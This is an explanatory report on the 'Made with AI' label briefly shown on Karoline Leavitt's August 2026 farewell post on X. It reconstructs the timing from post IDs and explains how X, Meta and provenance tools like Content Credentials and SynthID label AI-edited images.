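# The "Made with AI" label on Karoline Leavitt's White House farewell post

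## What happened to the farewell post

On 12 August 2026 Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, announced her resignation in a long post on X (formerly Twitter). The post included two photographs of her with President Donald Trump, and X displayed the label "Made with AI" with it. The label was gone by the next morning. In the meantime, several news outlets had reported that she used AI in her farewell, though they disagreed on whether it was used for the text or a picture. No known public statement from Leavitt, the White House or X explains why the label appeared or why it disappeared.

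The press secretary speaks for the president and takes reporters' questions. Leavitt gave her first briefing on 28 January 2025, at 27, the youngest person ever to hold the post. *Karoline Leavitt to Step Down as White House Press Secretary* (Wang, 2026) traces her work for Trump back to 2018, when she was a student intern in the White House office that answers the president's mail. She later ran communications for the Republican congresswoman Elise Stefanik, lost a race for Congress in New Hampshire, and became a spokesperson for MAGA Inc., a super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) that supports Trump. She became national press secretary of his campaign in January 2024. As White House press secretary, she was known for sharp retorts to reporters, and *Karoline Leavitt’s Most Memorable Moments as White House Press Secretary* (Lee, 2026) collected several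 of them on the day of the announcement. Those reporters, with whom she had argued for a year and a half, were the people most likely to notice an odd line on her last big statement.

X shows the "Made with AI" label under a post to indicate that something in it was made or altered with AI. The label applies to the whole post and does not show which part it refers to. In Leavitt's post, it could have referred to the text or to either of the two photographs. The label would have looked the same if an AI model had written every sentence, if someone had used an AI tool to tidy the background of one picture, or if the label was a mistake. The wording also does not show whether the person posting turned the label on or X's own systems added it.

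### The announcement

Trump first announced Leavitt's departure on Truth Social, the social network his company runs. He wrote that she would leave at the end of the month to spend more time with her young children and become one of his "top outside advisors" as Republicans tried to win the midterm elections. Leavitt published her own post from the account @karolineleavitt minutes later.

Leavitt spent much of the post giving thanks, and she called the job "the honor and adventure of a lifetime". The German broadcaster DW quotes her thanking Trump for her time in the Oval Office, trips abroad to meet foreign leaders and travel around the United States. Lee reproduces lines in which she says she was most grateful for the chance to speak on his behalf at the podium. She added that she had "relished holding the liberal media accountable".

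Leavitt gave her family as the reason for leaving. Her second child, a daughter, was born on 1 May, and Leavitt had recently returned from maternity leave. She called caring for a new baby while doing the job the "most rewarding yet challenging season of my life". She wrote that since her return she had felt unable to be the mother her two children deserved while also giving the office the time and attention it required. OPB's *White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt, youngest person to hold role* (2026) quotes that sentence in full, including the phrase "bittersweet decision", which several headlines used.

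The post was also a political message. According to The Week's *‘Bittersweet decision’* (2026), Leavitt wrote that Trump had asked her to stay on as an outside adviser and an advocate for the Republican Party. She also wrote that the country faced "an existential threat" from an increasingly extremist Democratic Party. She closed by thanking the president and his staff and said she looked forward to cheering them on for the "next two and a half years", roughly the rest of Trump's term.

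Both photographs showed her with Trump. In the first, they were speaking to the press outside the White House. The Daily Beast's *Karoline Leavitt, 28, Busted Using AI in Exit Statement* identified this picture as the apparent reason for the label, because Leavitt's hair, face and figure looked different from those in a similar picture that a Getty Images photographer had taken on 15 July 2025. A similar picture is weaker evidence than the original file would be, since pose, lens and light can change how a person looks. The article hedged its comparison with "appeared" and "seemed", unlike its headline.

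### How soon the label appeared

The first sightings of the label can be dated to the second because the number in each X post's web address contains the time of posting. X's developer documentation describes this numbering scheme, which is called Snowflake. Each number combines a timestamp, the number of the server that issued it, and a counter that separates items created in the same millisecond.

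WS-DL's *Reverse TweetedAt* (2026), a technical note from a university research group that studies web archives, gives the layout. Written in binary, the number has 41 digits for the timestamp, followed by 10 for the server and 12 for the counter. Dividing by 2^22 and rounding down therefore strips off the last 22 digits and leaves the timestamp alone. That timestamp counts milliseconds from a moment in November 2010, so one more step is needed: adding 1,288,834,974,657 converts it to the usual computer count of milliseconds since the start of 1970. For Leavitt's post the sum runs:

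2087625708554100999 ÷ 4,194,304 = 497,728,755,129 (rounded down)

497,728,755,129 + 1,288,834,974,657 = 1,786,563,729,786

The result corresponds to 19:42:09 UTC on 12 August 2026, or 3:42 in the afternoon in Washington.

Two journalists pointed out the label in posts on X soon afterwards. Raw Story's *Karoline Leavitt's sentimental goodbye post was 'made with AI'* (2026) links to both posts, so the same calculation can be done for them.

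| Post | Number | Timestamp after division | Time (UTC) | Time since Leavitt's post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karoline Leavitt | 2087625708554100999 | 497,728,755,129 | 19:42:09 | – |
| Latika Bourke | 2087626457430339792 | 497,728,933,675 | 19:45:08 | 2 min 59 s |
| Drew Harwell | 2087629329568018567 | 497,729,618,446 | 19:56:33 | 14 min 23 s |

*TweetedAt* (2019), an earlier note by the same group, WS-DL, warns that the numbers are reliably in order only to within about a second. An error that small does not matter for a three-minute gap.

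According to Raw Story, the Australian reporter Latika Bourke drew attention to the label with an eyes emoji, which usually means "look at this". Drew Harwell, a technology reporter at *The Washington Post*, was more explicit. He quoted Leavitt's line about having spoken "with great pride" of the administration's accomplishments and added that X had the post marked as "Made with AI". His statement about the marking was correct, but he put it next to a sentence from the text, and a reader could easily have concluded that the label was about the text.

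Bourke was more than eleven minutes ahead of Harwell, although Raw Story mentions him first and says that she noticed "too". Someone else may have been earlier still, since these are only the sightings that the press reported.

Bourke opened Leavitt's post, saw the label and wrote her own post within 179 seconds, so the label must have appeared sooner than that. It is therefore very unlikely that someone at X added it after looking into readers' complaints. Most likely the label appeared with the post or almost immediately after it. That timing fits equally well whether the person who published the post switched the label on or X's software added it automatically.

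The post numbers also help settle a smaller disagreement about whether Trump or Leavitt posted first. The Daily Beast has Trump announcing the departure "shortly before" her post, while Atlanta Black Star's *‘Got to be Kidding Me!’*, published on 17 August, puts his message after her announcement. Truth Social grew out of Mastodon, open-source social networking software whose post numbers also contain the time, in a slightly different format that requires dividing by 2^16 and adding nothing. If Truth Social has kept that format, Trump's post, number 117084211457388624, dates from 19:34:45 UTC, a little over seven minutes before Leavitt's. The Daily Beast's order is almost certainly right.

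### The question to the White House

News sites reported the label that same afternoon. *Karoline Leavitt torn apart after her exit note is flagged* (Burris, 2026) has the earliest publication time among the reports that put the label in the headline, 4:20 p.m. in Washington. However, the page was still changing at 7:28 that evening, so the headline may have been written after the article was first published. Raw Story's report followed at 5:06 and The Daily Beast's at 5:43.

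The Daily Beast asked the White House what in the post was AI-generated. The question presupposed that something was, which no outsider had established, but an answer would still have settled most of the matter. Whoever prepared the post would know whether anyone had turned the label on by hand, where the two photographs came from and what software they had passed through. X should be able to tell from its own records whether its systems had added the label.

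The article reported no answer from the White House. After an update at 7:13 p.m., it still named the first photograph as the likely cause and carried no editor's note or correction about the picture. No later reply from the White House is known, nor any comment on the label by Leavitt or X. Little can be concluded from this silence. It would be expected whether the label was right, wrong or an accident, because a press office whose head is leaving has other things to do that day than explain a small label.

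### The removal

IBTimes UK's *Karoline Leavitt Resigns* (2026), published the next morning, 13 August, at 10:00 British time, was the first report that the label had gone. It said the label appeared "within minutes" of the post, which agrees with the post numbers, and disappeared "by nightfall". The outlet presumably meant nightfall in Washington, a little after 8 p.m., because the sun had already set in London when Leavitt posted. If so, the label lasted at most about four and a half hours.

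The firmer evidence gives a wider range of about thirteen hours in which the label came off. Harwell described the label in the present tense at 3:56 p.m. Washington time, and it was gone by 5:00 the next morning, when IBTimes UK published its article. The reports from the late afternoon do not narrow this down much. The Daily Beast printed a screenshot of the post with the label, but this proves only that the label was there when somebody took the screenshot.

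That screenshot also matters because the label is now gone. Anyone who opens the post sees an ordinary farewell message with two pictures, and has to rely on other people's records to know that it ever looked different. Those records leave no serious doubt that the label was real. Two reporters at different organisations pointed to it within a quarter of an hour, one of them quoting its exact wording, and a news outlet published an image of it.

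On 17 August, Atlanta Black Star returned to the story and called it "unsubstantiated" whether Leavitt had relied on AI, citing the label's removal. The conclusion is sound, but the removal is a poor reason for it. The claim that AI wrote her message was just as unsubstantiated while the label was still up, because it was unclear what the label referred to. The removal also does not show that the label was wrong, since whoever removed it may have decided it was an error or merely found it embarrassing. No public record shows who removed it or why.

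Leavitt stayed in the job for two more weeks. Welch (2026), in *Karoline Leavitt Reflects on Final Day as Trump's Press Secretary*, gives Thursday 27 August as her last day, but Olohan, in *Karoline Leavitt Departs Trump White House To Praise And Gratitude*, gives Friday. In a television interview that Thursday, she called the work "the adventure of a lifetime", nearly the phrase she had used in the post. She said she was going back to work at MAGA Inc., according to the Washington Examiner's *Leavitt will return to Trump-aligned super PAC*.

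## How X applies and removes the label

The "Made with AI" label was less than six months old when Leavitt posted her farewell. A post can get the label in three ways: the person posting can turn on a switch in X's app or website, or flag the post in a separate scheduling tool that passes the choice on to X, or X's own systems can add it. How Leavitt's post got the label affects who can remove it.

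### Origins of the label

Nima Owji, an independent researcher who looks for unreleased features in apps, found the label before X announced it. BuzzInContent's *X introduces Made with AI label for creator posts* reproduces his 22 February 2026 post about it. Social Media Today reported that, at the time, X watermarked images and videos from its own chatbot, Grok, but did not require users to disclose AI use in their posts. A new switch would let users mark a whole post as containing "synthetically generated content", whichever tool made the content.

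According to PiunikaWeb, Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said the company wanted the label because people open X to find out what real users think, and disclosing AI-generated content was essential to the platform's long-term value. He also said that much of the text from large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, came from real people using them to communicate, not from automated accounts. X was therefore considering AI-generated text as well as fake pictures from the start. Bier added that his team was working on more than a simple switch.

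X's account for creators announced "content disclosures" on 1 March in a post about the "Paid Partnership" label, which marks posts that someone has paid for and is in the same new menu as the AI label. Ngugi (2026), in *X Rolls Out “Made with AI” Label for Content Creators*, reported the AI label the next day, and Roboin Blog's *X adds AI labels and paid partnership labels to enhance content transparency* (2026) reported on 3 March that people could add both labels to new and existing posts. The blog belongs to a web developer who builds tools for X's users and tests its features, and much of what outsiders know about how the label behaves comes from those tests. Also on 3 March, however, Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026) still described the AI switch as a test with no timeline, so X probably released it to accounts in stages.

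X also has a "Manipulated Media" label, which its owner, Elon Musk, announced in late January 2026. PetaPixel's *Elon Musk Announces ‘Manipulated Media’ Label on X Images* (2026) found no information on exactly how the label worked, and noted that it was missing from a manipulated photo of a protester's arrest in Minnesota that the White House had recently shared. The "Made with AI" label on Leavitt's post is milder, because it only discloses the use of AI and doesn't suggest that the picture is misleading. People can put it on their own posts without admitting to anything improper.

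### The switch in the posting screen

Roboin Blog's *How to set the "Made with AI" label on X posts* explains how to add the label manually. Tapping the small flag icon at the bottom of the screen for writing a post opens a menu called "Content disclosure", which has one switch for paid partnerships and one for AI. The AI switch is captioned "Mark this post as containing synthetically generated content". When the poster turns it on and publishes, the label appears under the post.

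A user could add the label by accident, but it would take at least two taps, one to open the menu and one to turn on the switch. On some phones, the user must also scroll the row of icons sideways to see the flag icon. The most likely mistake would be to hit the AI switch while aiming for the paid-partnership switch next to it, but a White House press secretary has no obvious reason to put a paid-partnership label on a farewell message.

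The poster can also use the same switch after publication by opening the post, tapping the menu button at the top right, and choosing "Content disclosure" or, in some versions, "Add/remove content disclosure". Someone could therefore have added the label after Leavitt's post went out, but they would have had less than three minutes to do so before Latika Bourke drew attention to the label.

BuzzInContent describes the switch for the manual label as covering text, images and videos, so the label can refer to any part of a post. X has not explained which uses of AI call for it. Someone could turn it on in good faith after asking a chatbot to fix a paragraph's grammar or after generating an entire video. Roboin Blog's *What does "Made with AI" on X posts mean* gives writing a first draft and changing part of an image as examples of AI use that the label might refer to. It also points out that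 a label posters set themselves does not prove they used AI.

### Labels that X adds itself

That article, from early March, stated that X did not add the label automatically, but this was soon out of date. By 24 March, when Roboin Blog's *Why is "Made with AI" automatically added to my X posts?* first appeared, several users had reported labels they had not set. Bier acknowledged the automatic labels and, in Roboin's paraphrase, said they were part of an effort to protect the global town square of the next era.

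When someone attaches an image that X's system classifies as generated or edited by AI, a notice appears with the words "AI-generated content detected", and the post gets the label. X has not published its criteria for this classification. The notice's internal name is COMPOSE_VIEW_C2PA_AI_DETECTED_TOAST. A "toast" is a message that pops up briefly on the screen, and "C2PA" refers to Content Credentials, the signed data in a media file about how it was made. Roboin's comparison of three AI-generated images suggests that X does not rely on Content Credentials alone.

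"Compose view" in the name refers to the posting screen, so X apparently checks an image while the poster is preparing the post or at the moment of publication. An automatic label would then be there from the beginning, as Leavitt's seems to have been. Whoever published her message may also have seen the notice. But a pop-up is easy to miss, especially when someone is about to publish a major announcement, and anyone who did see it might not have realised that it would lead to a public label.

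Some users complained that X had labelled posts they had made without AI. Outsiders cannot easily check these complaints, since people may forget or not know that their phone's photo editor uses AI. The complaints do show that an automatic label can surprise the person who posted, which a manual label is unlikely to do.

### Scheduling tools

Many organisations write their posts in software that lets a team prepare and schedule messages for several social networks, rather than in X's app. These tools connect to X through its programming interface, a set of commands that X accepts from other software.

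X's *Create or Edit Post*, part of its developer documentation, lists a true-or-false setting called made_with_ai that a tool can send with a post. If it is true, X labels the post. The documentation defines the setting as "Whether this Post contains AI-generated media". *Create Posts*, a version of the same documentation from shortly before Leavitt's farewell, also uses the phrase "AI-generated media". Neither mentions AI-generated text, which has no setting of its own.

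The label is so vague because of how these commands are structured. A post can include up to four media items, and the software sends their identification numbers in one group of settings. The made_with_ai setting is outside that group and applies to the whole post. When a post has two photographs, as Leavitt's did, the software cannot specify that only one of them involved AI.

Buffer, a widely used scheduling service, has an "AI-Generated" switch below the text of a post. When the switch is on, Buffer shows a preview of the label and passes the setting to X when the post is published. The switch works for original posts but not for reposts or quotes. It is independent of Buffer's AI writing assistant, so a post drafted with the assistant gets no label unless the user turns the switch on, and a post written without AI can also be labeled. Typefully's *X Content Disclosures* shows that the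 competing service added the same option on 22 April.

A label set this way is still a manual label, because a person chose it. But that person may never have seen X's own wording, and the tools describe the choice differently:

| Where the poster sets the label | What the poster is disclosing |
|---|---|
| X's posting screen | "synthetically generated content" |
| X's programming interface | "AI-generated media" |
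| Buffer | a post "created or edited with AI" |
| Typefully | content "generated or significantly assisted by AI" |

If a speechwriter uses a chatbot to shorten two sentences of a long statement, the statement counts as edited with AI under Buffer's description. It probably does not count under Typefully's, because the help was minor, and it does not count under the definition in X's documentation, because text is not media. The label reads "Made with AI" whichever description the poster had in mind.

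Scheduling tools can also cause labeling mistakes. Upload-Post's *Labeling AI-Generated Content* describes a single setting that adds the equivalent label on TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and X. A team that turns it on for one network can accidentally label the post on the others too. There is no evidence that Leavitt or her staff used such a tool.

### What X requires of posters

No known X rule required Leavitt to label her post, even if AI had written all of it. The relevant section of X's general rules, *Authenticity* (2025), predates the label by ten months. It forbids sharing media as authentic if someone has "significantly and deceptively altered, manipulated, or fabricated" it and the result can cause widespread confusion on public issues, affect public safety or do serious harm. It explicitly allows people to share manipulated media in ways that do not deceive. A flattering retouch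 of a portrait would be very unlikely to break this rule, and the rule does not mention AI-written text.

X introduced a narrow requirement to disclose AI-generated content on 3 March 2026. The United States and Israel had begun air strikes on Iran a few days earlier, and AI-generated footage of the war was spreading on the site. 404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI-Generated War Footage* (2026) quotes the announcement, in which Bier said that anyone who posted AI-generated videos of an armed conflict without disclosing it would lose their share of X's advertising and subscription income for 90 days. A second violation would permanently exclude them from that income. The penalty affects only people whom X pays for their posts, and the videos stay online. Engadget called the requirement X's first rule on disclosing AI content of any kind.

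Bier also said X would find violations through Community Notes, the system in which users write and rate corrections to posts, and through "meta data (or other signals)" from AI tools. X was therefore already planning to check files for traces of AI three weeks before Roboin's article about automatic labels, although the announcement was about payments rather than labels.

Several accounts make the label sound more compulsory than it was. Ngugi's article first says the feature requires creators to be open about AI, then describes a switch they can ignore. Typefully tells its customers that X "expects" the disclosure. Neither cites a rule that requires it. Part of the confusion may come from the label for paid promotion, which arrived in the same menu at the same time, because X's policy does require people to disclose paid promotion. Governments were also pushing platforms towards compulsory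 labels. BuzzInContent mentions India, where the technology ministry had told large platforms to label AI-generated material clearly and embed identifiers in it.

Because the label is voluntary, it would be somewhat surprising if someone had deliberately added it to Leavitt's post by hand. They would have chosen to disclose the use of AI in a personal message that political opponents were sure to read closely. A careful staff member might do that, particularly in an office with its own AI policy, but most people who get help from a chatbot do not disclose it.

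### Who can take the label off

A poster can add or remove a manual label through the menu of the published post. Anyone with access to the account can do this in a few seconds without X's permission. For labels that come from a scheduling tool, Buffer explains only how to turn the setting off before publication. X's menu would presumably also remove these labels after publication, since the poster chose to add them, but Roboin did not test this.

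In Roboin's test, the developer uploaded an image made with ChatGPT, and X automatically labelled the post. When the developer opened the "Content disclosure" menu to remove the label, the switch was grey and did not respond. Roboin concluded that posters can remove labels they set themselves but not those that X has added.

This was one person's experience with one labelled post, and the developer used an Android phone and a Windows computer, not an iPhone. The article dates from 24 March, and the developer added a list of the devices and software versions on 10 June, which suggests that the switch was still locked then. YouTube has a similar lock. *Disclosing use of GenAI content* tells creators that they cannot adjust the disclosure on content that contains Content Credentials. If they could, anyone who wanted to pass off an AI-generated video as real could turn the label off.

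X made no known announcement between June and mid-August that it had unlocked the switch or created an appeal process for the label. *Authenticity* ends with a general offer of appeal to people who think X has made a mistake, but the offer follows a list of penalties, such as suspension and reduced reach, that does not include labels. X may have accepted complaints about labels through the appeal form anyway, or changed the switch without announcing it, as technology companies often do with small features.

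If Leavitt's label was manual, she or a colleague could simply have turned it off after seeing the reaction. If it was automatic and the lock still worked as it had for Roboin, someone at X had to remove it, either at the White House's request or after an internal check. That is quite possible within the thirteen hours or so in which the label vanished, since a White House office can reach people at X far more easily than an ordinary user can. Editing the post might also have removed the label. According to its documentation, X lets posters edit a published post, but the documentation does not explain what then happens to an automatic label. No known report mentions an edit in this case.

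The removal is slight evidence that the label was manual, because manual labels were easier to remove. The lack of any duty to disclose is evidence against this, and neither is strong enough to settle the question.

### The labels of November 2026

On 10 November, three months after Leavitt's post, X's head of brand safety, Michael O'Herlihy, showed examples of new AI labels at the Brand & AI Safety Summit in New York. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the new labels show how AI contributed to a post as well as whether it did, and give more detail on why X's automated system flagged it. Leavitt's post had a long text and two photographs, and this detail could have told readers which part prompted the label.

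The new design also makes labels easier for posters to dispute, because X now gives a specific reason, which it didn't before. For example, someone told that X had flagged a photo's background could explain that they had only cropped the photo, or supply the original. Hutchinson writes that X hopes to use such responses to train its detection system. This could reduce false positives, provided that X can tell honest objections from dishonest ones, since people who did use AI also have a reason to object.

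O'Herlihy said X had come to rely more on automated tagging because it is much faster. Hutchinson warned that false positives could annoy creators. The labels were still in development when he wrote, so posts kept the plain "Made with AI" line that had appeared under Leavitt's farewell.

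## What can trigger the label in a photograph

X's software checks attached pictures for signs of AI, so if the label on Leavitt's post was automatic, one of her two photographs probably triggered it. The photograph could still be real, because many ordinary editing tools now use AI for small repairs, and a picture repaired this way can contain the same technical traces as one generated entirely by a chatbot.

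Suppose a photographer takes a picture of two people talking outside a building, with a stranger behind them. An editor removes the stranger with an AI eraser, which fills the gap with plausible wall and grass. The two people look exactly as the camera recorded them, but a small part of the picture is now AI-generated. A platform could detect this edit by reading the Content Credentials in the file, searching the pixels for a watermark, or running an AI detector on the picture. These methods can easily give different results for the same photograph.

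### Content Credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, develops the standard for Content Credentials, the signed record of a file's history. People often call the data itself "C2PA" too. The group's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), published two weeks before Leavitt's post, explains how AI tools should fill in the record.

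When the editor saves the picture without the stranger, the program writes a set of statements called assertions. One lists the editing steps in order. Because the editor started from an existing photograph, the first step is "opened", with a reference to the original picture. The next is "edited", with the time, the name and version of the software, and a code for the kind of material involved. Another assertion contains a hash, a short string of characters that the program calculates from the file's contents. Any change to the contents would produce a different hash.

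The program then gathers references to these assertions into a "claim" and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. If someone later alters the picture, it no longer matches the hash, and altering the record makes the signature fail. A valid signature therefore shows who signed the record and that nothing has changed since, but not that the record was correct when it was signed. For example, a program could wrongly list a simple crop as an AI edit and still produce a valid signature.

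The codes separate AI-made pictures from edited ones:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | An AI model created the material, without existing media as its main input |
| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | Generative AI corrected, enhanced or added to existing material |
| compositeSynthetic | The picture combines several elements, at least one of them from generative AI |
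| humanEdits | A person made the change |

For a picture that a chatbot generates from a written request, the record lists the step "created" with the first code. For the photograph of the two people, it lists "opened", then "edited" with the second code. C2PA gives an almost identical example, in which an editor uses AI to remove a tree from the background. The record in that example includes a rectangle 415 pixels wide and 390 high around where the tree stood, and a note that the tool removed a tree. In a 12-megapixel photograph, that rectangle would cover about 1.3% of the picture. A platform could draw a box around only that area. Programs that cannot record the exact area may omit the rectangle.

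A platform can therefore tell a tidied background from an invented scene if it reads the codes together with the steps. In another of C2PA's examples, a program opens an existing picture and enhances it with AI. The enhancement has the code trainedAlgorithmicMedia, which is also used for a wholly generated image. The code presumably describes what the AI contributed at that step. But a platform that only searched the file for this code would treat an enhanced portrait the same way as a generated image of an invented person.

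The person who publishes a photograph may also not know that its history includes an AI edit. If a colleague brightens the photograph in another program that supports Content Credentials, the newest entry is a human edit, but it refers back to the earlier version, whose record includes the AI eraser. If a press office receives a picture from a photographer, has a designer adjust it and lets a third person publish it, that person's post could get an AI label because of something the photographer did.

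This metadata, the information stored in a file alongside the picture, is often lost by accident, and anyone can remove it deliberately, according to *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), a description of Google's watermark. A screenshot, for example, leaves it out because it copies only what is on the screen. *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024) reports that PetaPixel took a photograph Instagram had marked because of a small AI edit, pasted it into a blank Photoshop document and saved it again. Instagram did not mark the new file.

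The same edited photograph may therefore get a label when the editor posts it directly but not when someone posts a screenshot of it. A file without Content Credentials could have any origin, but a valid record of an AI edit is good evidence that somebody used an AI tool, even if the edit was trivial. Files with such records are common. According to Roboin Blog, pictures edited with Magic Eraser, the Google Photos tool for removing people and objects, contain Content Credentials, so the editor in the example could create the record on a phone without knowing it exists.

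### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the picture, so it can survive when the metadata disappears. Google's watermark, SynthID, was in more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025, according to Gowal and colleagues.

SynthID consists of two neural networks. The encoder takes a finished picture and changes its pixels slightly, in a pattern that people cannot see. The decoder examines a picture and produces a score for whether the pattern is there. In simplified form, Google trains the pair to solve this problem:

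minimise E[ℓ(g(f(x)), +1) + ℓ(g(x), −1)], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is a picture, f is the encoder and g is the decoder. The penalty ℓ is high when the decoder is wrong. The first term applies when it misses a mark, and the second when it finds one in an unmarked picture. E is the average over many pictures. The condition limits d, the visible difference between the original and the marked version, to a small amount ε. During training, Google also compresses, crops and otherwise alters the pictures before the decoder examines them, so that the decoder learns to find the mark after ordinary handling.

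To decide whether a picture has a watermark, Google compares its score with the scores of pictures known to have none. It counts how many of those score at least as high, adds one, and divides by the number of comparison pictures plus one. If four out of 9,999 unmarked pictures score at least as high, the result is 5 ÷ 10,000, or 0.0005. A platform that accepts one false alarm per thousand unmarked pictures would report a watermark, because 0.0005 is below 0.001. The system can also return no answer when a case is unclear.

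Gowal and colleagues tested a version of SynthID meant for outside companies on 10,000 photographs, using 30 kinds of alteration. They set the threshold so that the decoder wrongly flagged an average of 0.1% of unmarked pictures under the harshest alterations. It found 99.98% of the watermarks when the strength of the alterations varied at random and 99.72% at the harshest settings. In the hardest test, which combined several harsh alterations, it found about 98%. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a platform that checked a million unmarked photographs would wrongly flag about a thousand.

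A bigger problem for the picture with the stranger erased is that a correct result can mislead. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says SynthID shows whether Google's AI models "generated or edited" something. If the eraser tool marks the whole finished picture, the decoder will find the watermark as easily as in a fully generated image. If the tool marks only the filled patch, the result is harder to predict, and Gowal and colleagues list handling "fractional watermarks" as future work. The watermark can also contain a short hidden message, 136 bits in the version they tested, which could in principle identify the tool, but a platform that uses only the yes-or-no result can't tell from it how much of the photograph is real.

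A missing SynthID watermark proves little, because many AI tools do not use SynthID, although the number that do has grown. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced on 19 May that the company was using it alongside Content Credentials, so by August an image from ChatGPT could have both. Google also names Kakao and ElevenLabs as adopters of SynthID. X has not disclosed whether it checks for SynthID.

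### AI detectors

Developers build an AI detector by training a model on many real and AI-made pictures. The model learns statistical differences between them, such as in texture and image noise, so the detector doesn't need a signal that the AI tool was designed to leave. For a new picture, it produces a score, which most services display as a percentage.

A score of 99.9% shows how strongly the detector classifies a picture as AI-made. It does not mean that AI made 99.9% of the picture, or that the detector is wrong only once in a thousand such cases. Only tests on similar pictures can establish how often the detector is right, and that rate also depends on how common AI pictures are among those it checks.

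Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 95% of AI pictures and wrongly flags 1% of real photographs. If 100 out of 10,000 pictures are AI-made, the detector flags 95 of them and 99 of the 9,900 real ones, so more than half of the pictures it flags are real.

The photograph with the stranger removed is a difficult case for a detector that gives one score for the whole picture. Almost all of it came from a camera, so the small generated patch may not affect the score much. Heavy smoothing with a conventional tool could conceivably affect the score more, because it changes the texture of the entire image. Gowal and colleagues consider detectors generally less reliable than watermarks, and add that even a reliable detector would not necessarily show where a picture came from. They work on a rival method, but their second point is hard to dispute, because a detector's score does not include the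 name of a tool or a list of edits.

### Roboin's three images

In March 2026, Roboin Blog published the only detailed public test of X's automatic labels. The developer made one image each with Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT and ran them through a detector from Hive, a content moderation company. Hive rated all three as AI with 99.9% confidence. The developer then posted the images on X, which labelled only the one from ChatGPT.

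| Image from | Tool supports Content Credentials | Tool used SynthID in March 2026 | Hive's score | X's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | No | No known use | 99.9% | No |
| Gemini | Yes | Yes | 99.9% | No |
| ChatGPT | Yes | Not yet announced | 99.9% | Yes |

This result rules out some simple explanations, at least for these images. If X had used a detector that worked like Hive's and labelled everything with a high score, all three images would have got the label. If X had looked for SynthID, it should have caught the Gemini image, because Google watermarks all its AI-generated pictures. If X had labelled every file with Content Credentials that mention AI, it should also have caught the Gemini image, as long as the credentials were still in the file. X also evidently did not label everything from Grok, its own chatbot.

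But the "C2PA" in the internal name of X's notice suggests that Content Credentials trigger it. Programmers usually name a message after what triggers it, and X's engineers would have had little reason to include "C2PA" if the check had looked only at pixels. The name is still weak evidence of how the label worked in August, because engineers often add a new method to old code without renaming anything.

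Perhaps X could read ChatGPT's record but not Gemini's, as other platforms have had similar gaps. In March 2026 Indicator, a publication about online deception, made more than 200 AI images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. According to IPTC, the news industry body that maintains the source codes, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI. But some images from Meta's AI tool were labelled on Instagram and not on LinkedIn, TikTok or YouTube. Meta stores the source code in a different part of the file, the section for ordinary photo metadata, so whether a platform recognises an AI image can depend on where the tool has put the information. Indicator did not test X, so this explanation of Roboin's result is a guess.

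Three images are too few to be conclusive. If X labelled 90% of Gemini's images, a test of only one would still have a one-in-ten chance of using an image that X missed. Roboin also found posts by users who said X had labelled their Gemini images. The blog lists which tools support Content Credentials, but not whether the uploaded files still contained them. Saving an image the wrong way could have removed them before X's software checked it.

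A better test would change one thing at a time. Someone could upload a ChatGPT image as the original file and again as a screenshot. If X labelled only the original, the metadata would be the likely trigger, and if it labelled both, X would have to be using something in the pixels. Roboin's test used only wholly AI-generated images, so it does not show how X treats a real photograph with a small generative edit, which is the more interesting case for Leavitt's post. The tester could check this by uploading a real photograph before and after removing a bystander with Magic Eraser.

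### When real photographs get an AI label

Meta, which has more public experience with such photographs, introduced a label with the same wording, "Made with AI", in May 2024. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* says the company applied it when people disclosed using AI or when it detected "industry standard AI image indicators". Heise's *Meta labels real photos as AI-generated* identifies these indicators as metadata in the C2PA and IPTC formats. Meta's software therefore read the kind of data that the name of X's notice refers to.

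Photographers began to complain within weeks. PetaPixel reported on a picture of the Galata Tower in Istanbul that got the label after the photographer removed a speck of dust in Photoshop. In *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024), the site reproduced the problem by removing a speck from the sky in a beach scene with Generative Fill, Photoshop's generative AI tool. Photoshop's Spot Healing Brush and Content-Aware Fill could have produced the same result without triggering the label. PetaPixel's *Instagram’s ‘Made With AI’ Tag is Inaccurate, Misleading, and Needs to Go* (2024) describes the same difference between the tools for a photographer who wants to remove a trash can.

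Two editors could therefore remove the stranger from the same photograph and produce indistinguishable pictures, but Instagram would label only one of them. The label depended on the tool, not on how much the photograph had changed. The labels on pictures edited with Generative Fill were not strictly false positives, because the photographers had used AI. But most people would take "Made with AI" to mean that AI had produced the photograph, not that it had removed a speck of dust.

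Meta reached a similar conclusion about its own "Made with AI" label. Its case study for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, acknowledges that minor AI edits had triggered the label and that this surprised many creators. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" to cover both AI-made and AI-edited pictures. Less than two years later, X introduced a label that also read "Made with AI".

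Meta also labelled a real photograph by Pete Souza, a former White House photographer. The label later disappeared, and Heise concluded that Meta had apparently removed it. This is a precedent for a platform quietly removing an AI label from a prominent person's picture, but it does not show who removed Leavitt's.

Complaints continued after the wording changed. In September 2026 The Verge reported on another series of strange labels on Instagram, which by then read "AI Content". According to gen-ai.news' summary of the report, *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026), users found the label on photographs they had edited with the background remover in the design program Canva, while AI-generated pictures went unmarked. AInauten's *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* reports that people complained that Meta was labelling images they had neither made nor edited with generative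 AI.

If these users were right, their cases were false positives. Software can remove a background by finding a person's outline and deleting everything else, without generating any part of the picture. The label may have appeared because Meta's system misread metadata or because a detector reacted to the way Canva processes pictures. Users may also have forgotten an earlier edit, as with the complaints about X.

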